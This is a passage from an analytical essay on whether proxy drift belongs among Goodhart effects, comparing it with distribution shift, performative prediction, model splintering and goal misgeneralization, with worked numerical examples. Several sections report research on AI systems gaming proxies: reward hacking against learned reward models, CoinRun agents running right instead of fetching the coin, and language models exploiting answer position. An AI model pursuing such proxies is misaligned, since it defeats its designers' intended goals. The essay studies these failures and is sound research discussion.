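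The correspondence with the older variants is loose in other ways too. Mateusz equates causal Goodhart with a failure to understand causal structure, but *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* warns that misunderstanding the structure can also lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart, and that such cases are not causal Goodhart.

### Regressional Goodhart may not involve a collapse

Supporters of inclusion can also argue, without relying on the Convergence typology, that the existing four variants don't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, which requires optimization to cause a collapse. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that regressional Goodhart involves any collapse. Height was a decent but imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected for it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall.

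The arithmetic supports this. If M is the sum of G and independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 for G and 0.25 for the noise, then the best estimate of G is 0.8 × M at every level of M. It is 0.8 when M is 1 and 2.4 when M is 3. The rule a user has learned therefore still holds among the highest scorers. *Constructing Goodhart* similarly concludes that when a proxy is the goal plus noise, pushing the proxy further still improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions, so a Goodhart effect requires substantial additional assumptions.

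*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* acknowledges that the correlation coefficient is usually lower within a narrow range of high scores than across the full range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this effect, but according to the post, Garrabrant probably did not have it in mind.

If the criticism is right, regressional Goodhart involves no collapse, so it meets only the optimization pressure half of Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Supporters of including drift, which involves a collapse without that pressure, can then ask why Manheim and Garrabrant waive the collapse requirement but not the pressure requirement. Opponents can reasonably answer that all four variants involve optimization pressure.

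### Four candidate definitions

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers four possible definitions of Goodhart's law. G1 is Strathern's wording and G2 is Goodhart's own. According to G3, people who try to optimize a goal through an imperfect but correlated proxy will often fail. G4 adds that they will fail by more than the imperfect correlation would lead them to expect. The post applies these to regressional Goodhart, and they can be applied to drift in the same way:

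| Definition | Covers regressional Goodhart? | Covers drift in a proxy that someone is using to optimize? | Covers drift in a measure that nobody acts on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: a measure stops being good once it becomes a target | No | No | No |
| G2: a regularity collapses under pressure for control | No | No | No |
| G3: optimizing through an imperfect proxy often fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| G4: it fails by more than the imperfect correlation explains | No | Yes | No |

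A target can drift, but becoming a target isn't what spoils it, so G1 and G2 exclude drift. G3 includes it because the only requirement is that the attempt fails. (Read literally, G3 leaves out a proxy that was perfect until it drifted, which can hardly be intentional.)

G4 includes drift because the error it causes remains after averaging over many cases, unlike ordinary noise. In the two-group population, a user who relies on the old slope of 0.92 expects 1.84 units of G when M is 2. After group B has grown, such cases average 1.04 units, a shortfall of 0.8.

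The post favours G4 on the grounds that the word "Goodhart" suggests something going wrong unexpectedly. This helps the case for including drift, because adopting G4 would remove regressional Goodhart, which the current taxonomy includes, and could admit drift, which it omits. But the post never discusses drift, and this result may be unintended.

Manheim replied in the comments that much of his other work concedes or addresses the post's points. He pointed to his paper with Garrabrant, which he said draws a clearer connection between Goodhart's law and the way "tails come apart" (the highest scorers on one measure are rarely the highest on another, even if the two are correlated). He did not choose between the four definitions or say what collapses in regressional Goodhart.

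Manheim also said in his reply that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This suggests another way to accommodate drift, which might be a new cause of familiar failures instead of a fifth mechanism. A user can end up in a different regime by selecting too hard or because the boundary has moved, and the relationship between M and G there is the same in both cases.

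### What a fifth category would need

Anyone who still wants a fifth category has to define it. A workable definition would require that a user adopts a proxy while it is valid, that the relationship between M and G then changes for reasons that don't depend on anyone optimizing M, and that the user, still relying on the old relationship, does worse than they could have by acting differently. This excludes proxies that never worked, causal and adversarial Goodhart, and drift that harms nobody because no one acts on the measure.

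The category would also need a simple model, like those Manheim and Garrabrant give for their variants. In that model, either the amount of G that comes with each unit of M has to change, or a boundary has to move. A change from G = M + x to G = M + y at some date isn't enough. If y is lower than x, the user will be disappointed, but the highest available M will still be the best choice.

Suppose, then, that each unit of M yields b<sub>t</sub> units of G at time t, and that raising M from zero to a given level costs M²/20 in the same units. The best choice is M = 10b<sub>t</sub>. When b is 1, the user chooses M = 10, which yields 10, costs 5 and leaves a net gain of 5. If b falls to 0.4 and the user doesn't notice, M = 10 yields only 4 and still costs 5, for a net loss of 1. Choosing M = 4 would have left a net gain of 0.8. The avoidable loss is therefore 1.8, and in general it is

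5 × (b<sub>old</sub> − b<sub>new</sub>)².

A change half as large would cause a quarter of the loss. The formula gives the same loss when b *rises* by 0.6, because the user then does too little of something that has become more worthwhile. But that user gets a better result than expected and the proxy has become more useful, so it would be odd to call this a Goodhart failure.

Finally, this view needs a way to tell drift from a change in regime. The natural test is to vary either M or time while holding the other fixed. A loss caused by raising M is extremal Goodhart, and a loss caused by the passage of time is drift.

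This test works less well when both change. In the boundary example, where cases beyond the boundary are worth five less, suppose the user raises M from 8 to 12 while the boundary falls from 10 to 6. G drops from 8 to 7. If the user moves first, G drops to 7 before the boundary falls and then stays there, so drift causes none of the loss. If the boundary moves first, G drops to 3 and the user then recovers 4 by selecting harder, so drift causes a loss of 5. How much of the loss to call drift therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the start and end points are the same.

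### Does every mistake become Goodhart's law?

The main objection to including drift is that the definition that includes it also includes nearly every decision based on a wrong model. Some of Mateusz's own examples show this, such as the belief, before Kepler, that planets move in circles at constant speed. An astronomer who used that model to aim an instrument at Mars would miss, and would then see that aiming somewhere else would have been better. This meets both of Mateusz's conditions, although Mars did not respond to the astronomer and nobody was pursuing a proxy.

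A theory can cover many fields without being this permissive about causes. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a single account of what they call proxy failure in economics, machine learning, ecology and neuroscience. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Tailless rats soon appeared, and some residents began breeding rats for the money. John and colleagues argue that using an imperfect proxy to reward or select creates a pressure that tends to push the proxy away from the goal. The pressure needn't involve intention, so the account can include embryos and peacocks, but it has to come from the use of the proxy, and drift doesn't come from that use.

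A small model in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also shows the difference between a broad and a narrow definition. True value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources mean that 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can't exceed 20. As a first approximation, Neth defines proxy failure as true value eventually going down as someone maximizes the proxy, which here is happiness. Someone who starts with 3 of each and maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 of each ends up at the same point, but true value rises from 4 to about 4.25, so there is no proxy failure.

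By Mateusz's definition, the second person may well have suffered a Goodhart failure. If happiness and beauty had always risen together, this person would have expected a total of about 8.5, and pursuing both equally would have achieved about 6.6. Mateusz compares the result with what the user expected and could have had, while Neth looks for a decline during optimization. Drift can easily cause the shortfall Mateusz describes, but Neth's model does not include drift, since its values and resources never change.

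Supporters of inclusion can avoid most of this objection by giving up Mateusz's definition and keeping the narrower fifth category. That category excludes Kepler's predecessors, whose circular orbits were never right, and the drug developers who may have mistaken a symptom for a cause. It still covers cases such as an outdated credit score, where a proxy once worked and someone kept acting on it after the world changed. The category is manageable, and people who rely on measures have reason to care about it.

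It is less clear that the category belongs under Goodhart's name. Goodhart's law is a warning that putting pressure on a measure tends to spoil it, and drift does not support that warning. But if *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* is right, regressional Goodhart does not support it either. Anyone who wants to keep regressional Goodhart and exclude drift must therefore distinguish them by optimization pressure alone, and accept that a Goodhart effect can occur without the collapse that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires.

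## The view that drift and Goodhart effects are both distribution shift

In both drift and Goodhart effects, the user of a proxy learned a relationship from one set of cases and is applying it to another set where it no longer holds. This mismatch is distribution shift, so both can naturally be seen as kinds of distribution shift. On this view, Goodhart effects are the part that optimization causes, and drift is a part that would happen without optimization.

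Manheim and Garrabrant note that a form of extremal Goodhart occurs in statistics and machine learning as "out of sample prediction", which here means predicting cases unlike those the model was fitted to. In one version, someone fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are too small to notice in the observed data, and selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.01M², and M has only ever ranged from 0 to 5. Within that range, the simple rule G = M is never off by more than 0.25. At M = 100, the rule predicts 100, but the true value is 0. The rule would be just as wrong if economic growth, rather than selection, had raised M to 100 in every case.

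The other variants also fit this view. If a user only selects cases by their M, the distribution of M changes among the chosen cases, but each value of M still tends to go with the same G. This is covariate shift with M as the only feature, and it describes both regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal and adversarial Goodhart change the relationship between M and G. For example, once a developer has built enough windmills to slow the wind, a given wind speed in the old records corresponds to less power than before. A statistician who saw only the data would call this concept drift. Changes not caused by optimization can also be either covariate shift or concept drift.

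### How optimization changes the environment

An argument that has circulated on AI alignment forums explains why hard optimization so often produces a distribution shift. People learn a proxy in a particular environment, and optimizing anything hard enough changes that environment until the assumptions that made the proxy a good one no longer hold. After that, optimizing the proxy further is little better than acting at random.

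For example, suppose the value of a school's teaching is the weekly hours of maths plus twice the weekly hours of reading. The school has always taught 10 hours of reading and between 1 and 4 hours of maths, so it can learn from its records only that more maths is better. It now teaches 2 hours of maths, for a value of 22. Raising maths to 10 hours increases the value to 30. But the week has only 20 teaching hours, so if the school raises maths to 20 hours, it has no time left for reading and the value falls to 20.

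Now suppose the school leaves maths at 2 hours, and a fuel shortage cuts the week to 9 teaching hours. Reading falls to 7 hours and the value falls to 16, but the proxy doesn't change. The same explanation covers the school's mistake in both cases. Reading hours changed for the first time, and the school could not have learned from its records how much they mattered.

A similar shift occurs when developers train an AI system against a learned reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate the system's behaviour. The reward model may be accurate for the kinds of behaviour in its training data. But the system is rewarded for finding higher-scoring behaviour, which may be unlike anything in those data.

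*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) connects Goodhart's law to distribution shift in its criticism of AI benchmarks. The paper is polemical and argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but this criticism doesn't depend on that conclusion. A static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution of tasks, so a high score can't show how a system will perform when the tasks change. Developers can also weaken the link between score and ability by training on the test questions, which Landgrebe and Smith call an extreme case of the same general problem. Here the population of systems taking the test has shifted, even though the leaked questions make the training and test data more alike. The score was informative about systems that had never encountered the questions, and people now apply it to systems that have.

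AI safety researchers have not always grouped these problems together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, listed distributional shift separately from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. This is weak evidence that the problems differ in kind, because a research agenda can separate problems that simply call for different work.

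### Model splintering

In *Generalised models*, a sequence of forum posts, Stuart Armstrong introduced model splintering, a broader attempt to describe what goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Model splintering happens when people or an AI system move from one imperfect model of the world to another, and a concept that was clear in the old model becomes ambiguous in the new one.

In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments where the model is valid, and probabilities that link some features to others. A reward function splinters when several natural ways of extending it to a new model disagree. Suppose an AI system learns to count one type of object in a factory where every object is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects give the same total until a furry red cube arrives. Colour then stops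 being a good proxy for the type of object, whether the cube came from a new supplier or from someone trying to fool the system.

One of Armstrong's historical examples is a clear case of drift. In middle-class Victorian England, you could infer a lot about someone who wore dresses in public, such as that she could not vote and, if married, could not own property. By the 1960s you could infer much less, because laws and customs had changed. Presumably nobody had been using dresses as a proxy to optimize for anything.

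Armstrong treats splintering as broader than Goodhart's law. He suggests that most problems in AI safety are variants of splintering, but warns that an idea that seems to fit everything may explain little. He objects to quantilisers, AI designs meant to avoid Goodhart problems by pursuing a reward only up to a point, because nobody knows where to set that point. He would have a system become more cautious when its reward function splinters, so its caution would depend on how unfamiliar the situation is, not on how hard it has been optimizing. This fits the view that Goodhart problems are a kind of distribution shift, although he doesn't put it that way. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes his later work on extending concepts sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.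 That problem also doesn't depend on what made the situation new.

A commenter on the original post objected that going out of distribution happens to a system, whereas splintering may be something a system does to itself by revising its own model. The objection also applies to proxies. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons about one might apply to the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention, because improving the environment is a different job from changing the learning system, but agreed that the options may be much the same once things have gone wrong. Drift and Goodhart effects can therefore share a category even if the difference in their causes matters for prevention.

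### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes mathematically the shifts that a model causes. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Standard machine learning assumes the same distribution D whichever model is in use.

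The usual response to a shift is to retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would return the same model. They illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for the bank's problem. Let X be +1 for riskier applicants and −1 for safer ones. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

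1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X.

The 0.2 is the difference that would exist without any model, and 0.2θ is the effect of the interest rates. From data collected before any model was in use, the bank estimates θ = 0.2. Once it uses that value, the true figure becomes 0.24. The bank retrains and adopts 0.24, which raises the true figure to 0.248, and repeated retraining converges on 0.25. At that value the predictions match the outcomes, so retraining no longer changes the model.

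A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, the model with the lowest squared error on the data it produces has θ = 1/3. Its predictions are too extreme for those data, where the true figure is about 0.27, but the data are easier to predict because the two groups are further apart. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to push risky applicants closer to default.

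The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* states when repeated retraining converges. The condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes slightly, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. Retraining therefore converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

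When the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose every driver stays away when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is 1/2 or more, so no jam happens, while a lower forecast guarantees one. A model that learns from the latest outcome will alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold.

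*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability, regardless of how the model affects the data. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The traffic example has no single stable model, so the result presumably allows for a mixture of models.

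How often the learner deploys a new model also matters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that each deployment causes another shift. A learner who never deploys avoids the shift but can't reach a stable model, while deploying too often may cause enough shift to hinder convergence.

Researchers in this field already put changes caused by a model in the same family as other changes. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) calls performative prediction a special case of learning under distribution drift, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses the term "performative concept drift". Perdomo and colleagues likewise describe concept drift as the more general phenomenon, because it can come from any source. (All of them use "drift" in a broader sense than "proxy drift".)

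But performative effects are not the same as Goodhart effects, because they can make a proxy more accurate. The bank's predictions widened the gap between risky and safe applicants, so risk became a *better* guide to default, though the applicants have reason to complain. Adversarial Goodhart is closer to strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

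Even strategic behaviour needn't damage every kind of validity. In their simulation of credit scoring, applicants can change some features, such as the number of credit lines they have open, but not their age, and these changes don't affect whether they default. Under the assumed costs, every applicant moves each changeable feature by the same amount. Everyone therefore looks safer by the same margin on the underlying score, so the ranking of applicants is as good as before, but a lender with a fixed cut-off approves too many of them.

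### Adding time

Perdomo and colleagues exclude drift by assuming that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. We can include drift by letting the distribution depend on time as well, and writing it as D<sub>t</sub>(θ). Validity can then change because t, θ, or both have changed.

Retraining works differently when the environment changes over time. In the bank example, suppose a slow change in the economy reduces the original difference between the groups, 0.2, by 0.01 each round. The bank always retrains on the last round's data, so its model is slightly out of date. If interest rates had no effect on default, the model would eventually overstate the difference by 0.01 each round. Because they do have an effect, each round's data partly reflect the previous model's higher predictions, and this feedback raises the error by 25%, to 0.0125.

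The same notation can divide a proxy's loss of validity into a part due to drift and a part due to use. Suppose the correlation between a proxy and its goal starts at 0.80. Some years later it is 0.65 at sites that never used the proxy and 0.40 at sites that did. Drift accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40 drop at the sites that used the proxy, and use accounts for the other 0.25.

The split is correct only if the sites are comparable, meaning that the sites that used the proxy would also have fallen to 0.65 if they hadn't used it. The comparison resembles decoupled risk in performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) defines as the expected loss of one model on the distribution that another model induces. The sites that didn't use the proxy show how well it performs on data that its use has not affected. "Use" also covers more than Goodhart effects, since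 a proxy can change its surroundings without anyone optimizing it.

Interaction complicates the division further. The figures above don't show what use would have done in a world that stayed the same. Suppose it would have lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.60:

| | Proxy not used | Proxy used |
|---|---|---|
| World unchanged | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| World changed | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Drift alone causes a loss of 0.15 and use alone causes a loss of 0.20, for a total of 0.35. The remaining 0.05 occurs only when both are present. This might happen if a recession weakened a credit score and also made applicants more desperate to game it. As with the moving boundary, the split depends on the order. Counting drift first attributes 0.15 to drift and 0.25 to use, while counting use first attributes 0.20 to each.

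Interaction can also make the combined loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If use alone would have lowered the correlation to 0.45, the separate losses add up to 0.50, but the actual loss was 0.40. Perhaps the recession would have ruined a part of the score that applicants had already made worthless. In that case, drift lowers the correlation by 0.15 at a site that doesn't use the proxy but by only 0.05 at one that does.

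The shares also depend on how validity is measured. Measured by the correlation, drift accounts for 37.5% of the original loss. If the user instead measures validity by the squared correlation, which is the share of variation that a straight line explains, validity falls from 0.64 to about 0.42 when the proxy is not used and to 0.16 when it is. Drift then accounts for about 45% of the loss. It is safer to report all the correlations than to say that drift caused some percentage of a failure.

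### An optimizer looks for the proxy's mistakes

Someone could accept all of this and still think that a single category hides the most important difference. M can be high because G is high or because M overstates G, so a search for high M tends to find the proxy's errors. Changes in the world happen regardless of where those errors are. In the earlier example, where only the top value, 1,000, was worthless, someone who kept the highest of a thousand draws had a 63% chance of choosing it. If an outside event had moved them to a random number instead, the chance would have been about 0.1%.

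*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems. A trained system whose objective differs slightly from the intended one may still behave roughly as its developer intended in many situations. Ordinary changes in circumstances might never expose the difference, but strong optimization can turn it into a serious failure.

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao 2026) argues that the difference also affects what a learner can achieve. Learning from changing data requires extra assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the data drift. Zhao holds that these assumptions are absent when the data respond to the learner, who then pursues "an object that moves because it is being chased". This seems too strong, because the condition that Perdomo and colleagues place on ε limits how far the data can move in response to a model, and retraining succeeds within that limit. Outside events can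 also change data faster than an assumed limit allows, as hospitals found in the spring of 2020.

Defenders of the common category can answer that direction is a property of a shift, so directed and undirected shifts can belong to one family. Let e be the amount by which M overstates G in a given kind of case, and let w be how many times as common that kind of case is after the shift as before it. If only the mix of cases changes, the average overstatement changes by

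Cov(w, e),

the covariance of w and e across the original cases. The shift does damage when it makes the most overrated cases more common.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of case, all with G = 2. M is also 2 for three of them but 10 for the fourth, so M overstates G by 2 on average. An optimizer who picks the highest M always selects the fourth kind, which raises the average overstatement by 6, the worst possible outcome. An outside event that leaves only one kind, chosen at random, has the same effect with a probability of one in four and otherwise lowers the average by 2, so the expected change is zero.

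This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot, because we learn little about how worried to be from knowing that both are distribution shifts if one has an expected loss of zero and the other reliably leads to the worst case. The formula is also incomplete, because causal and adversarial Goodhart can change e itself as well as the mix of cases. For example, people who breed cobras for a bounty create overrated cases that did not exist before.

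Still, the direction of a proxy's errors doesn't reliably show whether drift or optimization caused them. Drift can push errors consistently one way. If fevers from COVID-19 misled the sepsis model, they would have raised many patients' scores, and the errors would not have cancelled out. Optimization can be fairly harmless, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, where the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Sorting failures by direction would therefore group some drift with the worst Goodhart effects, even though nobody had been searching for high scores.

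## Whether drift is a case of goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that developers train to maximize a reward R and then place in a changed environment. The agent misgeneralizes if it now earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to be maximizing a different reward, R′.

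Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning system. They add the requirement that, in the new setting, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. Both papers use "goal" to mean what the system's behaviour appears aimed at achieving, and neither assumes that the system represents a goal internally.

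### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, running right had earned the same reward as going for the coin, and the agents had apparently learned to run right.

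An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the result needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent stood at the right-hand wall and kept jumping, with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

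*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. A success rate of 59% doesn't look especially low until you know that an agent ignoring coins would get 55%.

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, which made the agents much better at going for it. The reward function stayed the same, but in some levels the agents now had to get the coin, rather than just run right, to earn the reward.

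### Why the system must stay capable

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues the wrong goal, so the term doesn't cover a system that simply stops working. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learns to follow a partner who knows the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

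Langosco and colleagues propose telling the two failures apart by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for reacting to what it currently observes. In a small grid world, they estimated a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location were goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they hit a memorized route.

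The distinction matters because improving a system's abilities can help with one failure and worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. A more accurate model should make the system less clumsy in new situations, but if the system has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more competently.

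Unlike goal misgeneralization, proxy drift can occur without any system competently pursuing a goal. For example, a risk score has drifted if it becomes pure noise after a hospital changes its laboratory equipment.

### Where the proxy is and what the change does to it

In the cases of drift discussed so far, the proxy is a measure that people use, such as an alert or a credit score. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy is inside the trained system, and the developers may not know it exists until the system misbehaves. The official measure in CoinRun did not drift, since the coin was worth 10 points in both training and testing.

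A proxy can drift without goal misgeneralization, as an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows. An AI system answers questions about the weather using reports from a weather station. The station's wind gauge, which is the proxy, then drifts because it jams and always shows "no wind". Suppose the system's training reward depended on the actual weather, which someone checked at another station. If the system learned the intended goal and finds out about the jam, it will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from other measurements. If it learned to repeat the gauge's reading, it will keep reporting calm weather in a storm, which could be a case of goal misgeneralization.

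Goal misgeneralization also requires that the training feedback was correct. Incorrect feedback leads to a different problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. Langosco and colleagues note that the two problems can be distinguished by how the system scores on the original reward function. A system that has misgeneralized scores poorly, while one with a misspecified goal scores highly but does badly by its designers' standards.

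If developers keep training a system on a measure after it has drifted, feedback that was once correct now rewards the wrong thing, and the result is misspecification. If they stopped training before the measure drifted, all the feedback was correct when they gave it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that misspecification and goal misgeneralization can also occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

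The remaining difference is whether the change created the error or revealed an ambiguity that was already there. The CoinRun agent was disposed to ignore a misplaced coin from the end of its training, and anyone could have discovered this by moving the coin. Armstrong and colleagues showed how little information was missing. Their algorithm studied unlabelled images from 50 test levels and proposed two possible reward functions, and a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. (The algorithm is proprietary and the paper promotes it, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

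Some drift creates an error that nobody could have found earlier. For example, no test on this year's loans would directly show how a rise in interest rates next year will affect repayment. Other drift only reveals an existing weakness. In the example with two groups, M was always a poor guide to G within group B, and the weakness mattered more as that group grew. So although goal misgeneralization requires a revealed ambiguity, that doesn't distinguish it from every kind of drift.

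### Four cases

| Case | Where the proxy is | Was the training feedback correct? | What the change did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward model whose users' preferences change | In the reward model | Yes, at the time | Created an error | Proxy drift |
| A policy that learned a feature which predicted reward only in training | Inside the policy | Yes | Revealed an ambiguity | Goal misgeneralization |
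| A dashboard metric that nobody trains on | On the dashboard | There was no training | Either | Proxy drift |
| A frozen policy whose designers' goal has changed | In the old reward, if anywhere | Yes, for the old goal | Replaced the goal | Neither |

Suppose a company trains a reward model on ratings from users who like long answers, and two years later the users prefer short ones. This is concept drift, because the same answer now deserves a different score, and the reward model has lost validity. A chatbot that keeps writing long answers is still doing what the reward model rewards. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers have in mind, the objective they build into the system and the objective its behaviour reveals, and they attribute goal misgeneralization to a gap between the last two. Here the gap is between the objective the company has in mind and the one it built.

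Someone could object that the reward model learned to predict what users *liked that year*, although the company wanted it to predict what users *like*, and that the training data could not separate these goals. The reward model might meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition, because they count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well. But that tuning would use new ratings, which reflect a shift in taste towards short answers that had not happened when the company trained the model. A person interpreting the old ratings could not have known that this shift would happen.

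How quickly preferences change is partly an empirical question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions twice in each of three to five sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed 6–20% of the time on average. For people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, the error rates of models trained on their choices rose over time. This doesn't establish that their values drifted, because some people's changes looked like noise from tiredness or inattention. Such noise can make an accurate reward model look out of date even when people's preferences haven't changed.

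A changed choice can also come from better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from genuine value change. A user who stops ordering prawns after learning of an allergy still wants to stay healthy, so a model of that deeper preference would still be right. The verdict of drift therefore depends on what the company meant its reward model to measure. (The AI system may itself have influenced the preferences, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns, in which case some of the change is a performative effect.)

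CoinRun is the standard example of a policy that learned the wrong feature. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was true, but the models learned to favour that position. When the correct answers moved, this preference caused mistakes. This is goal misgeneralization if the models could still have answered the questions correctly.

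Suppose a shop displays its daily number of visitors on a dashboard as a sign of how well it is selling, and its customers gradually move to the shop's website. The number of visitors stops tracking sales, which is proxy drift. But no system learned to pursue visitors, and there was no training feedback. The managers might have learned to associate visitors with sales, but if they only look at the figure, they are not competently pursuing it.

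Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to deliver parcels as fast as possible and later decides that saving electricity matters more. Without retraining, the robot still delivers parcels quickly and would still score highly on its training reward, so it has not misgeneralized. The measure of speed also still tracks speed, but the company now has a different goal.

This last verdict is the most debatable. If G is defined as "whatever the designers want", the old reward has lost validity and the case counts as drift. It is more useful to separate a change in what the designers want from drift, because designers know when they have changed their own minds but may not notice when users' preferences change.

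If the designers retrain the robot, they may produce goal misgeneralization after all. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. They trained 96 of the agents on one target and then retrained them on another that differed in colour, shape or both. They also tested which of two objects the agents chose, using 276 possible pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. After retraining, agents still valued features of their first target, even those the second target lacked. A retrained robot might therefore save electricity in familiar warehouses but go back to prioritizing speed in a new one. The mazes are very simple, so this is a reason to check for the problem in larger systems, not evidence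 of how common it is.

### Situations that separate two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define exactly when a situation can distinguish a proxy goal from the true one. They call each possible set-up of the environment a level. In one example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

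A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible result on the true goal. In the distribution shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

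Ordinary training maximizes average reward, but in practice it stops at a policy whose average reward is within some small ε of the maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in training. When α is no greater than ε, training can produce that policy, which may lose more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but may lose more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is.

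The proposed alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective loses at most ε under any mix of the available levels. In the example above, the loss in deployment would be at most 0.02. Regret also provides the standard for poor performance that the earlier definition lacked.

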